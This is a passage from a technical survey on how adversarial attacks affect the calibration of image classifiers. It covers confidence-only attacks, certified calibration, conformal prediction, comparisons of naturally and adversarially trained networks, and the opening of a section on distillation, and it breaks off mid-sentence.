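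The difference in confidence can be large. Suppose a two-class network's logits change linearly with the image, and it classifies an image correctly with a confidence of 0.9999, so the correct logit leads by 9.21. An attack that moves the image 1.02 times the distance to the decision boundary gives the wrong class a lead of 0.18 and a confidence of 0.55. An attack that moves it twice the distance gives the wrong class a lead of 9.21 and a confidence of 0.9999. If all images behave like this one, the network's accuracy is zero under both attacks, but its ECE is 0.55 under the first and 1.00 under the second.

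An attacker can also set a minimum confidence directly. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) changes the stopping rule of standard attacks so that they succeed only once the wrong class's logit leads by at least $c$. With two classes, $c = 1$ guarantees a confidence of at least 0.73, and $c = 5$ guarantees at least 0.993.

An attack can be strong even when the network's confidence is low. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, optimised ImageNet pictures without limiting the size of the changes. When they raised a single wrong class, its confidence reached 1 almost immediately, but its logit could keep growing to about 4,000, compared with a maximum of about 52 for natural validation images. When they raised two wrong classes together, confidence stayed near 0.6 because it depends only on the difference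 between the two logits, which was about 0.4. In both cases, the share of images that also fooled a second network kept rising while the confidence hardly changed.

PGD can produce either high or low confidence, depending on its objective. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) compared two objectives for a network whose mistakes have different costs. The first is to make the network choose a particular wrong class, and the attacker does best when that class has a probability of 1. The second is to maximise the lowest expected cost of any prediction. If all mistakes have the same cost, that lowest expected cost is 1 minus the confidence, so the attacker does best when every class is equally probable.

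Hartnett and colleagues tested both attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, assigning each mistake a cost from 1 to 200. Attacks towards random classes reduced the network's accuracy from 68.3% to 57.0% and raised the average cost from 6.47 to 8.44. The cost-maximising attack reduced accuracy less, to 60.1%, but raised the average cost more, to 13.94.

In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an ECE of 0.496 under a one-step attack of size 8/255. A stronger attack that left the classifier always wrong and nearly certain would roughly double the ECE.

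### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also harm calibration without changing any predictions. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tried four such attacks on naturally trained networks. Each attack raises or lowers the probability of either the true class or the predicted class. The table gives the calibration error, which they calculated like ECE but with the same number of predictions in each group.

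| Attack | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ImageNet, limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Raise the true class | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Lower the true class | 0.188 | 0.472 |
| Raise the predicted class | 0.052 | 0.237 |
| Lower the predicted class | 0.119 | 0.252 |

On ImageNet, the calibration error of the same network, at the same accuracy and perturbation limit, ranges from 0.011 to 0.472 depending on the attack. Attacks that raise the probability of the true class improve calibration. Adversarial training reduces the attack's effect on calibration error on ImageNet but doesn't remove it.

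A broader study, by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also keeps the predicted class fixed and defines four attacks:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the two most probable classes.
- The overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones.
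- The random confidence attack moves each prediction towards a randomly chosen confidence.

With unlimited power, the third attack could lower the confidence of correct predictions to $1/K$ and raise that of wrong ones to 1. At accuracy $q$, the ECE would then be $q(1 - 1/K) + (1-q) = 1 - q/K$. For a network that classifies 88.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, this is 0.991.

The table shows what the attacks achieved in practice on CIFAR-100. They used a version of Square Attack against a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a Vision Transformer (ViT), a self-attention network, with 93.5%.

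| Attack | ResNet-50 ECE | ResNet-50 mean confidence | ViT ECE | ViT mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

Overconfidence attacks do little harm here because the networks are usually right. The ViT was already underconfident, so raising its confidence reduced its ECE. Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. For ResNet-50 predictions with confidence near 0.9, lowering the confidence by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries to the network, while raising it by the same amount took 36.5. The softmax function explains part of this difference. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 narrows the gap between the logits by 0.8,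 while going from 0.9 to 0.99 widens it by 2.4.

These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector separated ordinary Square Attack images from natural ones perfectly, scoring 100 on a scale where guessing gives 50, but it scored 70.5 on the underconfidence version. Another detector's score fell from 90.1 to 54.2.

Obadinma and colleagues then tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

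| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training with calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration before the attack but not after it. Surprisingly, training on the calibration attacks protected the network less than ordinary adversarial training did, though it also reduced accuracy less. Three highly ranked networks from RobustBench had an ECE of 0.209 to 0.248 after the attack, but their ECE was already 0.137 to 0.190 before it, and they correctly classified only 62% to 69% of unattacked images.

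Obadinma and colleagues proposed compression scaling, which maps low confidences to a narrow range of high ones. It works because the network is still right on 88% of the images, so most of the low confidences are too low. It would make overconfidence worse against an attack that causes errors.

The maximum miscalibration attack requires the true labels, which a real attacker may not have. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) avoids this by assuming that confident answers are correct and unconfident ones are wrong, then lowering the confidence of the confident answers and raising that of the unconfident ones. After the attack, a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one between 26% and 46% of the time in every case tested, compared with 50% by chance. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks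 to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, by changing the links between nodes.

### Images crafted against another network

The zero-accuracy argument applies to attacks on the network that makes the predictions. In distillation, a teacher may instead have to label images crafted against its student, and it can get many of these right.

In the earlier example with two features, the result depends on which classifier the attack targets. The classifier trained on natural data was right on 24.0% of inputs attacked at full strength, with a mean confidence of 0.925. If the attacker instead targets the robust classifier, which uses only $x_1$, the attack shifts $x_1$ by 1 against the label and leaves $x_2$ alone. For inputs with label +1, the natural classifier's log-odds then have mean 12 and variance 32, so it is right 98.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.988. It is only slightly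 overconfident, although the permitted shift is the same. An attack crafted against a second natural classifier would be far more harmful, because with unlimited data both natural classifiers would have learned the same function.

For real images, few measurements report calibration on transferred attacks. Obadinma and colleagues crafted underconfidence attacks against the ViT and tested them on the ResNet-50, both naturally trained:

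| Images | ECE | Mean confidence | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.051 | 0.916 | 87–97% |
| Square Attack version | 0.104 | 0.780 | 68–88% |
| PGD version | 0.196 | 0.729 | 53–93% |

The last column follows because ECE is at least as large as the gap between accuracy and mean confidence. The attack transfers, but the errors are much smaller than the 0.572 that the Square Attack version caused on the ViT itself.

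The PGD images raised the ECE of a combined network, which averages the outputs of the ViT and the ResNet-50, only from 0.028 to 0.048. This small increase is misleading because the network became much less accurate. Its mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, so by the same bound its accuracy must have fallen from at least 89% to at most 69%, about as much as its confidence.

The attacks in this experiment were designed to lower confidence, whereas ordinary adversarial examples are designed to cause errors. The results therefore show that a naturally trained network can keep a moderate ECE on some transferred attacks, but they do not show how well calibrated it is on ordinary adversarial examples crafted against a student.

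### Certified calibration

Testing particular attacks can't rule out a worse one. Certification aims to bound the calibration error over every change up to a given size, usually by randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's outputs. If one class leads by a large enough margin, no change shorter than a certain Euclidean length can alter the combined prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as converting a separation between classes under noise into a guarantee.

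Emde and colleagues start from two such guarantees for each image $n$. The predicted class stays the same, and the confidence $z_n$ stays between a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$. For the simpler version of the Brier score, the worst case follows directly. With $c_n = 1$ if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise,

$$\max \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (c_n - z_n)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \bigl[c_n(1-l_n)^2 + (1-c_n)\,u_n^2\bigr]$$

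The attacker lowers confidence in each correct prediction and raises it in each wrong one as far as the limits allow. For instance, if confidence can fall to 0.62 in one correct prediction and rise to 0.68 in one wrong prediction, the worst score is (0.38² + 0.68²)/2 = 0.30.

The same confidences don't necessarily give the highest ECE. With bins of width 0.1, the correct prediction (0.62) and the wrong one (0.68) fall in the same bin. Its accuracy is 0.5 and its mean confidence is 0.65, so the ECE is 0.15. If the attacker raises the wrong prediction only to 0.59, it falls into the bin below. The gaps between confidence and accuracy then no longer cancel, and the ECE rises to (0.38 + 0.59)/2 = 0.485.

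The attacker therefore has to choose the bins and the confidences together, which makes this a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $a_{nm}$ be 1 if prediction $n$ goes into bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and let $z_{nm}$ be its confidence there. The problem is to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{nm}\,(c_n - z_{nm})\Bigr|$$

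Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin's limits and the certified limits $l_n$ and $u_n$. Emde and colleagues approximately maximize the calibration error under these constraints, using an iterative method that takes minutes. It found errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient-based search did. But an approximate maximum can be lower than the true one, so the result is an estimate of the worst case, and an attack might exceed it.

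They also trained networks on attacks designed to worsen either the Brier score or the ECE. The table gives the estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 for the best-calibrated networks among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy, which is the share of images provably classified correctly at that radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Brier attacks | ECE attacks |
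|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

Training on calibration attacks helps at the two larger radii, but even the best result at radius 1.00 allows an ECE of almost one half. On ImageNet, the improvement is only 1 to 2 percentage points.

The radii are also small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Changing them all by a single step of 1/255 moves it 0.22, more than the first two radii in the table. The analysis leaves out images whose predicted class can't be certified at the given radius, so it doesn't cover a naturally trained network that misclassifies every image under PGD.

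### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction replaces the single confidence with a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The basic version works as follows:

1. Take $n$ labelled images that played no part in training, and compute the score $1 - p_y$ for each, where $p_y$ is the network's probability for the correct class.
2. Find a threshold $Q$ that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. With 999 images, it is the 900th smallest score.
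3. For a new image, include every class $k$ with $1 - p_k \le Q$.

This works if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 900 is at least 90%. The network doesn't have to be calibrated. The guarantee is an average over images, so the chance for a particular image may be below 90%.

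An attack on the new image breaks exchangeability. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) therefore attack the calibration images too. If both attacks use the same method and strength, the images are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds. If the strengths differ, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct class) can miss the target. A stronger attack on the calibration images raises coverage, and a stronger attack on the new images lowers it.

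Since nobody knows a future attacker's strength, Qian and Xing aim to keep coverage within a range, such as 88% to 92% when the target is 90%. Their theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack shifts the interval of attack strengths for which coverage stays in that range without changing the interval's length, but in their experiments the interval got longer. They used only one-step attacks, so the results don't show what happens when a new image comes from a stronger method such as PGD.

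High coverage doesn't make the sets useful. If an attack always pushes the correct class's probability close to zero, the threshold $Q$ is close to 1 and the sets contain almost every class. A naturally trained network could thus reach 90% coverage under PGD, but its sets would give very little information about what an image shows. In Qian and Xing's experiments, adversarially trained networks produced much smaller sets.

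Another approach protects against any attack up to a given size, whatever its method. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out the usual argument, in which a high score means that a class fits the image. The method includes a class if its score could be above the threshold for at least one image within the permitted distance of the input. When the input is an attacked image, the original is one of these images, so the set contains every class in the ordinary set for the original. It therefore contains the correct class at least 90% of the time, provided that the original image is exchangeable with the calibration images.

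*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses randomised smoothing to bound the scores. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one noisy copy of each image, but its guarantee is weaker. It keeps coverage high enough on average, but an attack may still remove the correct class from some prediction sets.

Guarantees from Gaussian smoothing apply to changes of limited Euclidean length, and the attacks in standard tests may exceed that limit. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that an earlier smoothing method failed to maintain the desired coverage when the attacker could change every pixel value by 8/255.

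## Calibration of naturally and adversarially trained networks compared

Grabinski and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether robust networks estimate probabilities better under attack. They took 71 robust networks from RobustBench, most for CIFAR-10 and the rest for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They paired each with a naturally trained network of the same architecture and recorded the confidence of every prediction on natural images and under two attacks, PGD and Square Attack. The table gives the mean ECE on CIFAR-10.

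| Images | Naturally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Taken at face value, these figures confirm by a wide margin what Goldblum and colleagues suspected. But 0.67 for naturally trained networks on natural images is far too high for an ordinary ECE.

### What the figure of 0.67 could mean

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured an ECE of 0.025 for a naturally trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues' ResNet had an ECE of 0.046. The same Wide ResNet architecture appears several times among the 71 pairs.

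The paper by Grabinski and colleagues gives a general formula for the calibration error, without stating the exponent $p$ or how they grouped the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_p = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat p - P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p)\bigr|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

The ordinary ECE has $p = 1$. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest gaps, and as $p$ goes to infinity the formula approaches the largest gap among all the groups, however few predictions that group contains.

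If a network is right on 95% of images and is never underconfident, its calibration error can reach 0.67 only when $p$ is about 7.5 or more. Within a group of predictions with similar confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the group's error rate, because confidence is at most 1. The gap raised to the power $p$ can't exceed the error rate either. The error rate averages 0.05, so the calibration error is at most $0.05^{1/p}$, which is 0.05 for $p = 1$ and 0.22 for $p = 2$.

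Underconfidence does not seem to explain the high value. An ordinary ECE of 0.67 at 95% accuracy would require a mean confidence of about 0.3, but the paper describes the naturally trained networks as highly confident in both their right and wrong predictions. So either $p$ was large, or the table contains something other than the usual ECE.

The Square Attack result has the same problem. Charts in a workshop version by Grabinski and colleagues show that the natural networks kept roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under this attack, so overconfidence alone can't explain an ordinary ECE above 0.35.

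Only the PGD result for naturally trained networks is plausible as an ordinary ECE. These networks classified roughly 4% to 18% of the PGD images correctly, and an accuracy of 10% with a mean confidence of 0.78 would give an ECE of 0.68. Whichever formula was used, a network that is confident and nearly always wrong has a large calibration error, for the reason given in the previous section.

On CIFAR-100, the difference between the two kinds of network almost disappears. On natural images, the mean ECE is 0.31 for natural networks and 0.30 for robust ones. It is 0.28 and 0.21 under Square Attack, and 0.22 and 0.23 under PGD. The natural networks' slightly lower ECE under PGD means little, because their accuracy under that attack is only about 10%.

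The natural networks may also be unusual. Grabinski and colleagues trained the CIFAR ones with a weight decay of 0.01, twenty times the value they used for some robust networks of their own, and Guo and colleagues had found that more weight decay lowers ECE. The natural networks also had no extra training data, even when their robust counterparts did, so the pairs differ in more than adversarial training.

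The ECE table is thus weak evidence for the size of any advantage. Two other results don't depend on how the researchers calculated ECE. Robust networks had lower mean confidence in their wrong predictions than natural networks did. Under PGD, natural networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and robust networks were not.

### Can confidence reveal errors?

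If confidence is higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, a user can avoid many errors by rejecting the least confident predictions. A common measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidences give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all without changing their order does not affect it.

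Grabinski and colleagues report the AUC for six CIFAR-10 networks, in two groups of three. The last network in each group has a modified building block. One filters out high frequencies before shrinking the image inside the network, and the other learns the shape of its activation functions.

| Network | Natural images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, natural training | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
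| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Wide ResNet, natural training | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial, learned activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

This is better evidence for the conjecture than the ECE table. Under PGD, the naturally trained ResNet-18 is more confident in the wrong prediction over 90% of the time, and no positive temperature can correct that order in general. The robust networks separate right from wrong predictions well, though the naturally trained networks do slightly better on natural images.

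A network can have a high AUC without being calibrated. If its confidence is always 0.5 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, its AUC is a perfect 1, but the calibrated confidences would be 1 and 0. The modified building blocks may help, but the comparison includes only one published network with a learned activation, and both changes made little difference on images with ordinary corruptions.

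Grabinski and colleagues say in their introduction that robust networks are as weak as natural ones at detecting their own errors under attacks not used in training. They take Square Attack as the example because it uses random changes instead of gradients, and they conclude that robust networks overfit to the attacks used in training. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 pairs, the two kinds of network do perform almost equally under Square Attack. But the robust networks are not weak in the table, where their AUC is 0.97 or higher. The results are close because the natural networks do far better under Square Attack than under PGD.

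A likely reason is that Grabinski and colleagues' version of Square Attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes, when confidence is usually still low, while PGD continues past that point. A gradient-free attack that also continued might be just as misleading for a naturally trained network.

The attack on CIFAR-10 also seems to have been mild, because it left natural networks with more than half their accuracy. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Square Attack reduced a natural ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5%, while three robust ResNet-50s kept between 42% and 57%. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore not strong evidence that robust networks fail under unfamiliar attacks.

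Across 19 kinds of ordinary image corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, robust CIFAR-10 networks were much less overconfident than natural ones. But they were worse at distinguishing their correct predictions from their incorrect ones when the corruption changed the colours or contrast, as fog and brightness changes do.

### How adversarial training changes the logits

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the source of the lower confidence. They trained three ResNet-18s naturally and three adversarially on CIFAR-10. The naturally trained networks classified 94.5% of natural images correctly, but none under attack. The adversarially trained networks classified 74.0% of natural images correctly, and 41.5% under attack.

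The robust networks' largest logit was much smaller on average. This alone doesn't lower the confidence, since adding the same number to all ten logits leaves the softmax output unchanged. The more important quantity is the gap $g$ between the largest logit and the second largest. With ten classes, the gap limits the confidence to the range

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-g}} \;\le\; \hat p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

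A gap of 1 between the two largest logits gives a confidence between 0.23 and 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives one between 0.94 and 0.99. Confidence is lowest when the other nine classes are tied and highest when eight of them have negligible probability. In the robust networks, the most common gaps were close to zero and few were larger than 5. The natural networks had much larger gaps.

Resistance to attack leads to small gaps between logits. Suppose that changing every pixel by up to 8/255 can change the gap between two logits by at most 2, anywhere near the image. If the closest image that the network assigns to the other class is 16/255 away, the gap at the original image can't be more than 4. Large gaps near a class boundary require logits that change steeply there, which an attacker can exploit.

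The same limit keeps a robust network from becoming very confident in a wrong class. If an attack can shift the gap by 2 and the correct class leads by 0.5, the wrong class can end up leading by at most 1.5, which is a confidence of 0.82 with two classes. In a natural network, the correct class might lead by 8 and the attack might shift the gap by 20. The wrong class then leads by 12, and the network is more than 99.99% confident in it.

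This explanation also predicts that a robust network's large gaps should be informative, because the attack can't overcome them. Seguin and colleagues did find that in robust networks, images with a large gap were much more likely to withstand the attack, while in natural networks even a large gap gave no protection. This fits the high AUC of robust networks under PGD.

The logits also change during training. For most of the 200 epochs, a robust network was confident about only some of its training images. Late in training, its largest logits became high for almost all training images, as in a natural network, but remained low for most test images. A robust network's confidence on its training images can therefore be a poor guide to its confidence on new ones.

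### A robust network ranks images and classes differently

If adversarial training only shrank the logits, raising the temperature of a natural network would have the same effect. To check whether the two kinds of network differ in other ways, Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence and compared the rankings from different networks. Between natural and robust networks, 11.8% of images changed position by more than half the length of the list, compared with only about 1.1% between two robust networks.

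If the two rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 25%, because two independent random positions between 0 and 1 have a 0.25 chance of differing by more than 0.5. The natural and robust rankings are therefore related, but they still disagree this much about half as often as they would by chance. Robust networks tended to be confident about objects on plain backgrounds, and natural networks about a wider variety of pictures.

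The networks also differed in which other classes they ranked as likely. For each image, Seguin and colleagues ranked the classes by each network's logits and measured how much the top of the list overlapped between two networks. The lists were similar for two robust networks but often differed between a robust and a natural one.

The robust networks' lists were also more specific to the picture. Their lists for different pictures of the same class agreed less than the natural networks' lists did. For example, a natural network might rank "dog" second for nearly every cat picture, while a robust network's second choice would vary more from one cat picture to another.

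This difference in ranking matters for distillation at least as much as the overall level of confidence, because a student imitates all ten probabilities. But a different ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Neither the logit study nor Grabinski and colleagues' ECE measures whether the probability a robust network gives to "dog" matches the fraction of dogs among the attacked images to which it gives similar probabilities.

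### Lower confidence and underconfidence

Lower confidence improves calibration only if the network was overconfident before. Some architectures can lower confidence even without adversarial training, as two designs in Grabinski and colleagues' collection did. One keeps the features and the weights of the last layer at a fixed length, and the other combines three pretrained ResNet-50s. The natural and robust versions of both were much less confident than the other networks, but not necessarily better calibrated, because they were underconfident when right and still comparatively confident when wrong.

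A network can also be underconfident on natural images and overconfident on attacked ones. Let $c$ be its mean confidence in right predictions, $w$ its mean confidence in wrong ones, and $a$ its accuracy. Its overall mean confidence is $ac + (1-a)w$. If $c$ and $w$ stay the same while the accuracy changes, this equals the accuracy only at

$$a = \frac{w}{1 - c + w}$$

For instance, this accuracy is 71% when $c = 0.8$ and $w = 0.5$. The network might be right on 85% of natural images. Its mean confidence would then be 0.755, so it would be underconfident by about 0.10. Under an attack that lowers its accuracy to 50%, its mean confidence would be 0.65, so it would be overconfident by 0.15.

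Grabinski and colleagues found that Square Attack hardly changed the mean confidences of robust networks, and they took this stability as a sign of better calibration. The example suggests that the stability has a drawback as well as a benefit. Stable confidences keep an attacked network from becoming severely overconfident, but they can't match its accuracy at every level. A single temperature can't correct both the underconfidence and the overconfidence that result.

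In theory, adversarially trained networks should be underconfident on natural images, because training fits their probabilities to attacked images, on which they are wrong more often. This is why the robust classifier in the two-feature example was underconfident on natural inputs.

The measurements on real networks are less clear. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in Grabinski and colleagues' collection are wrong on about 8% to 20% of natural images, so if their mean ECE of 0.19 follows the usual definition, overconfidence can't explain most of it. But the 0.19 comes from the same table as the implausible 0.67, so it may be unreliable. Obadinma and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.035 on natural CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.052 for its naturally trained counterpart. Adversarial training therefore risks making a network underconfident on natural images, but it doesn't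 always do so.

Qin and colleagues compared Wide ResNets trained with the same settings. They included confidence-calibrated adversarial training, Stutz and colleagues' method, which uses lower target confidences for attacked images. On natural CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was 2.37%, compared with 2.49% for natural training. On natural CIFAR-100 images, it was 7.95%, compared with 6.11%. The method therefore did not usefully improve calibration on natural images.

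### Newer networks on ImageNet

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion from Grabinski and colleagues. It compares 11 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with naturally trained ones of the same or a closely related design. It measures calibration only on unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show which kind of network is better calibrated under attack.

The mean calibration error was 0.0056 for the natural networks and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones, and accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The evidence that adversarial training worsens calibration is weak. The difference is significant only at a threshold of 0.2, so a difference this large could appear up to about one time in five even if adversarial training had no effect. The 11 comparisons also use some natural networks twice, because two research groups published robust versions of the same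 design.

The errors look tiny because Hesse and colleagues report the geometric mean of two measures, the ordinary ECE and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error measures the gap between probability and accuracy separately for each of the 1,000 classes, using groups that adapt to the data. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, so most of the gaps are too. The geometric mean is the square root of the two errors' product, so an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0004 would give 0.004. If only the ECE changed, it would have to rise by almost half to move the combined error from 0.0056 to 0.0068.

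To find out why their result differed, Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison with the three designs that Grabinski and colleagues had used on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet. This time they used the ordinary ECE, which averaged 0.272 for the natural networks and 0.088 for the robust ones. The robust networks' earlier advantage had reappeared, and they concluded that it came from the limited choice of networks. Of their own 11 pairs, nine are ConvNeXts (a newer kind of convolutional network) or transformers, and two are ResNets.

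The natural networks' average ECE of 0.272 is odd. Overconfidence can't raise a network's ECE above its error rate, which is 24% for the ResNet-50 listed in the study. An average of 0.272 over three such networks is therefore hard to reach unless at least one is strongly underconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* also gives an ECE of only 0.05 for a natural ResNet-152. The three robust networks may have been better calibrated because of how these particular natural networks were trained, and not because ResNets are overconfident in general.

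The choice of networks probably explains much of the disagreement, but the training recipe may matter as much as the architecture. Lowering confidence improves the calibration of an overconfident network but worsens it for one that is calibrated or underconfident. Obadinma and colleagues' Vision Transformer, for example, was already underconfident on unattacked images, so adversarial training would have had no overconfidence to remove there.

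Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration error. This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because few of the models are strongly robust. On their robustness measure, which uses PGD and a one-step attack, some networks trained naturally but for a long time kept 47% of their accuracy, almost as much as the 52% kept by the adversarially trained group. Under AutoAttack, the naturally trained networks kept 5% and the adversarially trained group kept 68%.

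### Images that are easy to attack

The average calibration of a natural network can hide large differences between images. Qin and colleagues tested whether images that are easy to attack have worse probabilities even before anyone attacks them:

1. For each test image, find the smallest change, measured by its Euclidean length, that makes the network predict another class.
2. Sort the images by the size of this change and divide them into ten equal groups.
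3. Compare accuracy and confidence in each group, using the unaltered images.

Qin and colleagues grouped images by how easy they were to attack and measured calibration in each group. They used naturally trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. On all three datasets, accuracy and confidence were lower for images that were easier to attack, but confidence didn't fall enough to match accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was generally highest in the groups that were easiest to attack and close to zero in the hardest ones. However, the easiest group on ImageNet was relatively well calibrated, and Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

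Part of this pattern is unavoidable. A network can be overconfident by at most 0.01 on a group of images it classifies with 99% accuracy, but by up to 0.40 on a group it classifies with 60% accuracy. The finding is still useful because it shows where the calibration errors are. These images lie close to a boundary between classes, so a network should have low confidence on them, but a naturally trained network often doesn't.

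When Qin and colleagues trained the same network five times from different starting points, its probabilities also varied much more between runs for easily attacked images than for others. At least some of its confidence on these images must come from chance differences in training, since the images and their correct probabilities don't change between runs.

Their remedy uses this information without training on attacked images. It softens the labels of each group of training images by a different amount. After every epoch, it changes the target probability $t_r$ of the labelled class in group $r$ according to the results for similar held-out images:

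$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If the network has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80 on a group's held-out images, the target for that group falls by $0.1\alpha$. If the network becomes underconfident, the target rises, up to 1. The other classes share the remaining probability equally.

The table gives the ECE in percent for a Wide ResNet on natural images.

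| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Same softening for all images | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Softening by ease of attack | 0.64 | 2.27 |

Softening by ease of attack had a larger advantage over equal softening on corrupted images. For a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption, the mean ECE was 16.7% with natural training, 10.1% with equal softening, and 6.4% with softening by ease of attack. Knowing which images are vulnerable can thus improve a network's probabilities without the loss of natural accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy stayed at about 79%.

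However, the softened targets spread the remaining probability evenly, so "dog" and "ship" get the same share for a picture of a cat. The method corrects the network's confidence in its chosen class, but its targets don't indicate which other classes are plausible for a particular image.

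## Distilling from naturally trained and from adversarially trained teachers

A student imitates all of its teacher's probabilities. How much does it benefit when they are closer to the posterior class probabilities?

### Why a teacher's probabilities matter

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain the value of soft labels in terms of variance. If $\ell_k(x)$ is the student's loss on image $x$ when the label is $k$, the student's expected loss is

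$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_k p(k|x)\,\ell_k(x)\Bigr]$$

A teacher that outputs the true posterior lets the student's loss include every term of the sum, while a plain label gives only one term, drawn at random. Both give the right loss on average, but the loss computed with the teacher varies less from one training set to another.

The blurry picture shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30%, and a student outputs exactly these probabilities. With plain labels, its loss is 0.36 when the label is "cat" and 1.20 when it is "dog", which averages 0.611 with a standard deviation of 0.39. With the soft label (0.7, 0.3), the loss is 0.611 every time. If the label is certain, the soft label is the same as the plain one and has no advantage.

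Real teachers have errors. With $\tilde L$ for the average loss on $N$ images when the teacher's output $T(x)$ replaces the labels, Menon and colleagues prove that

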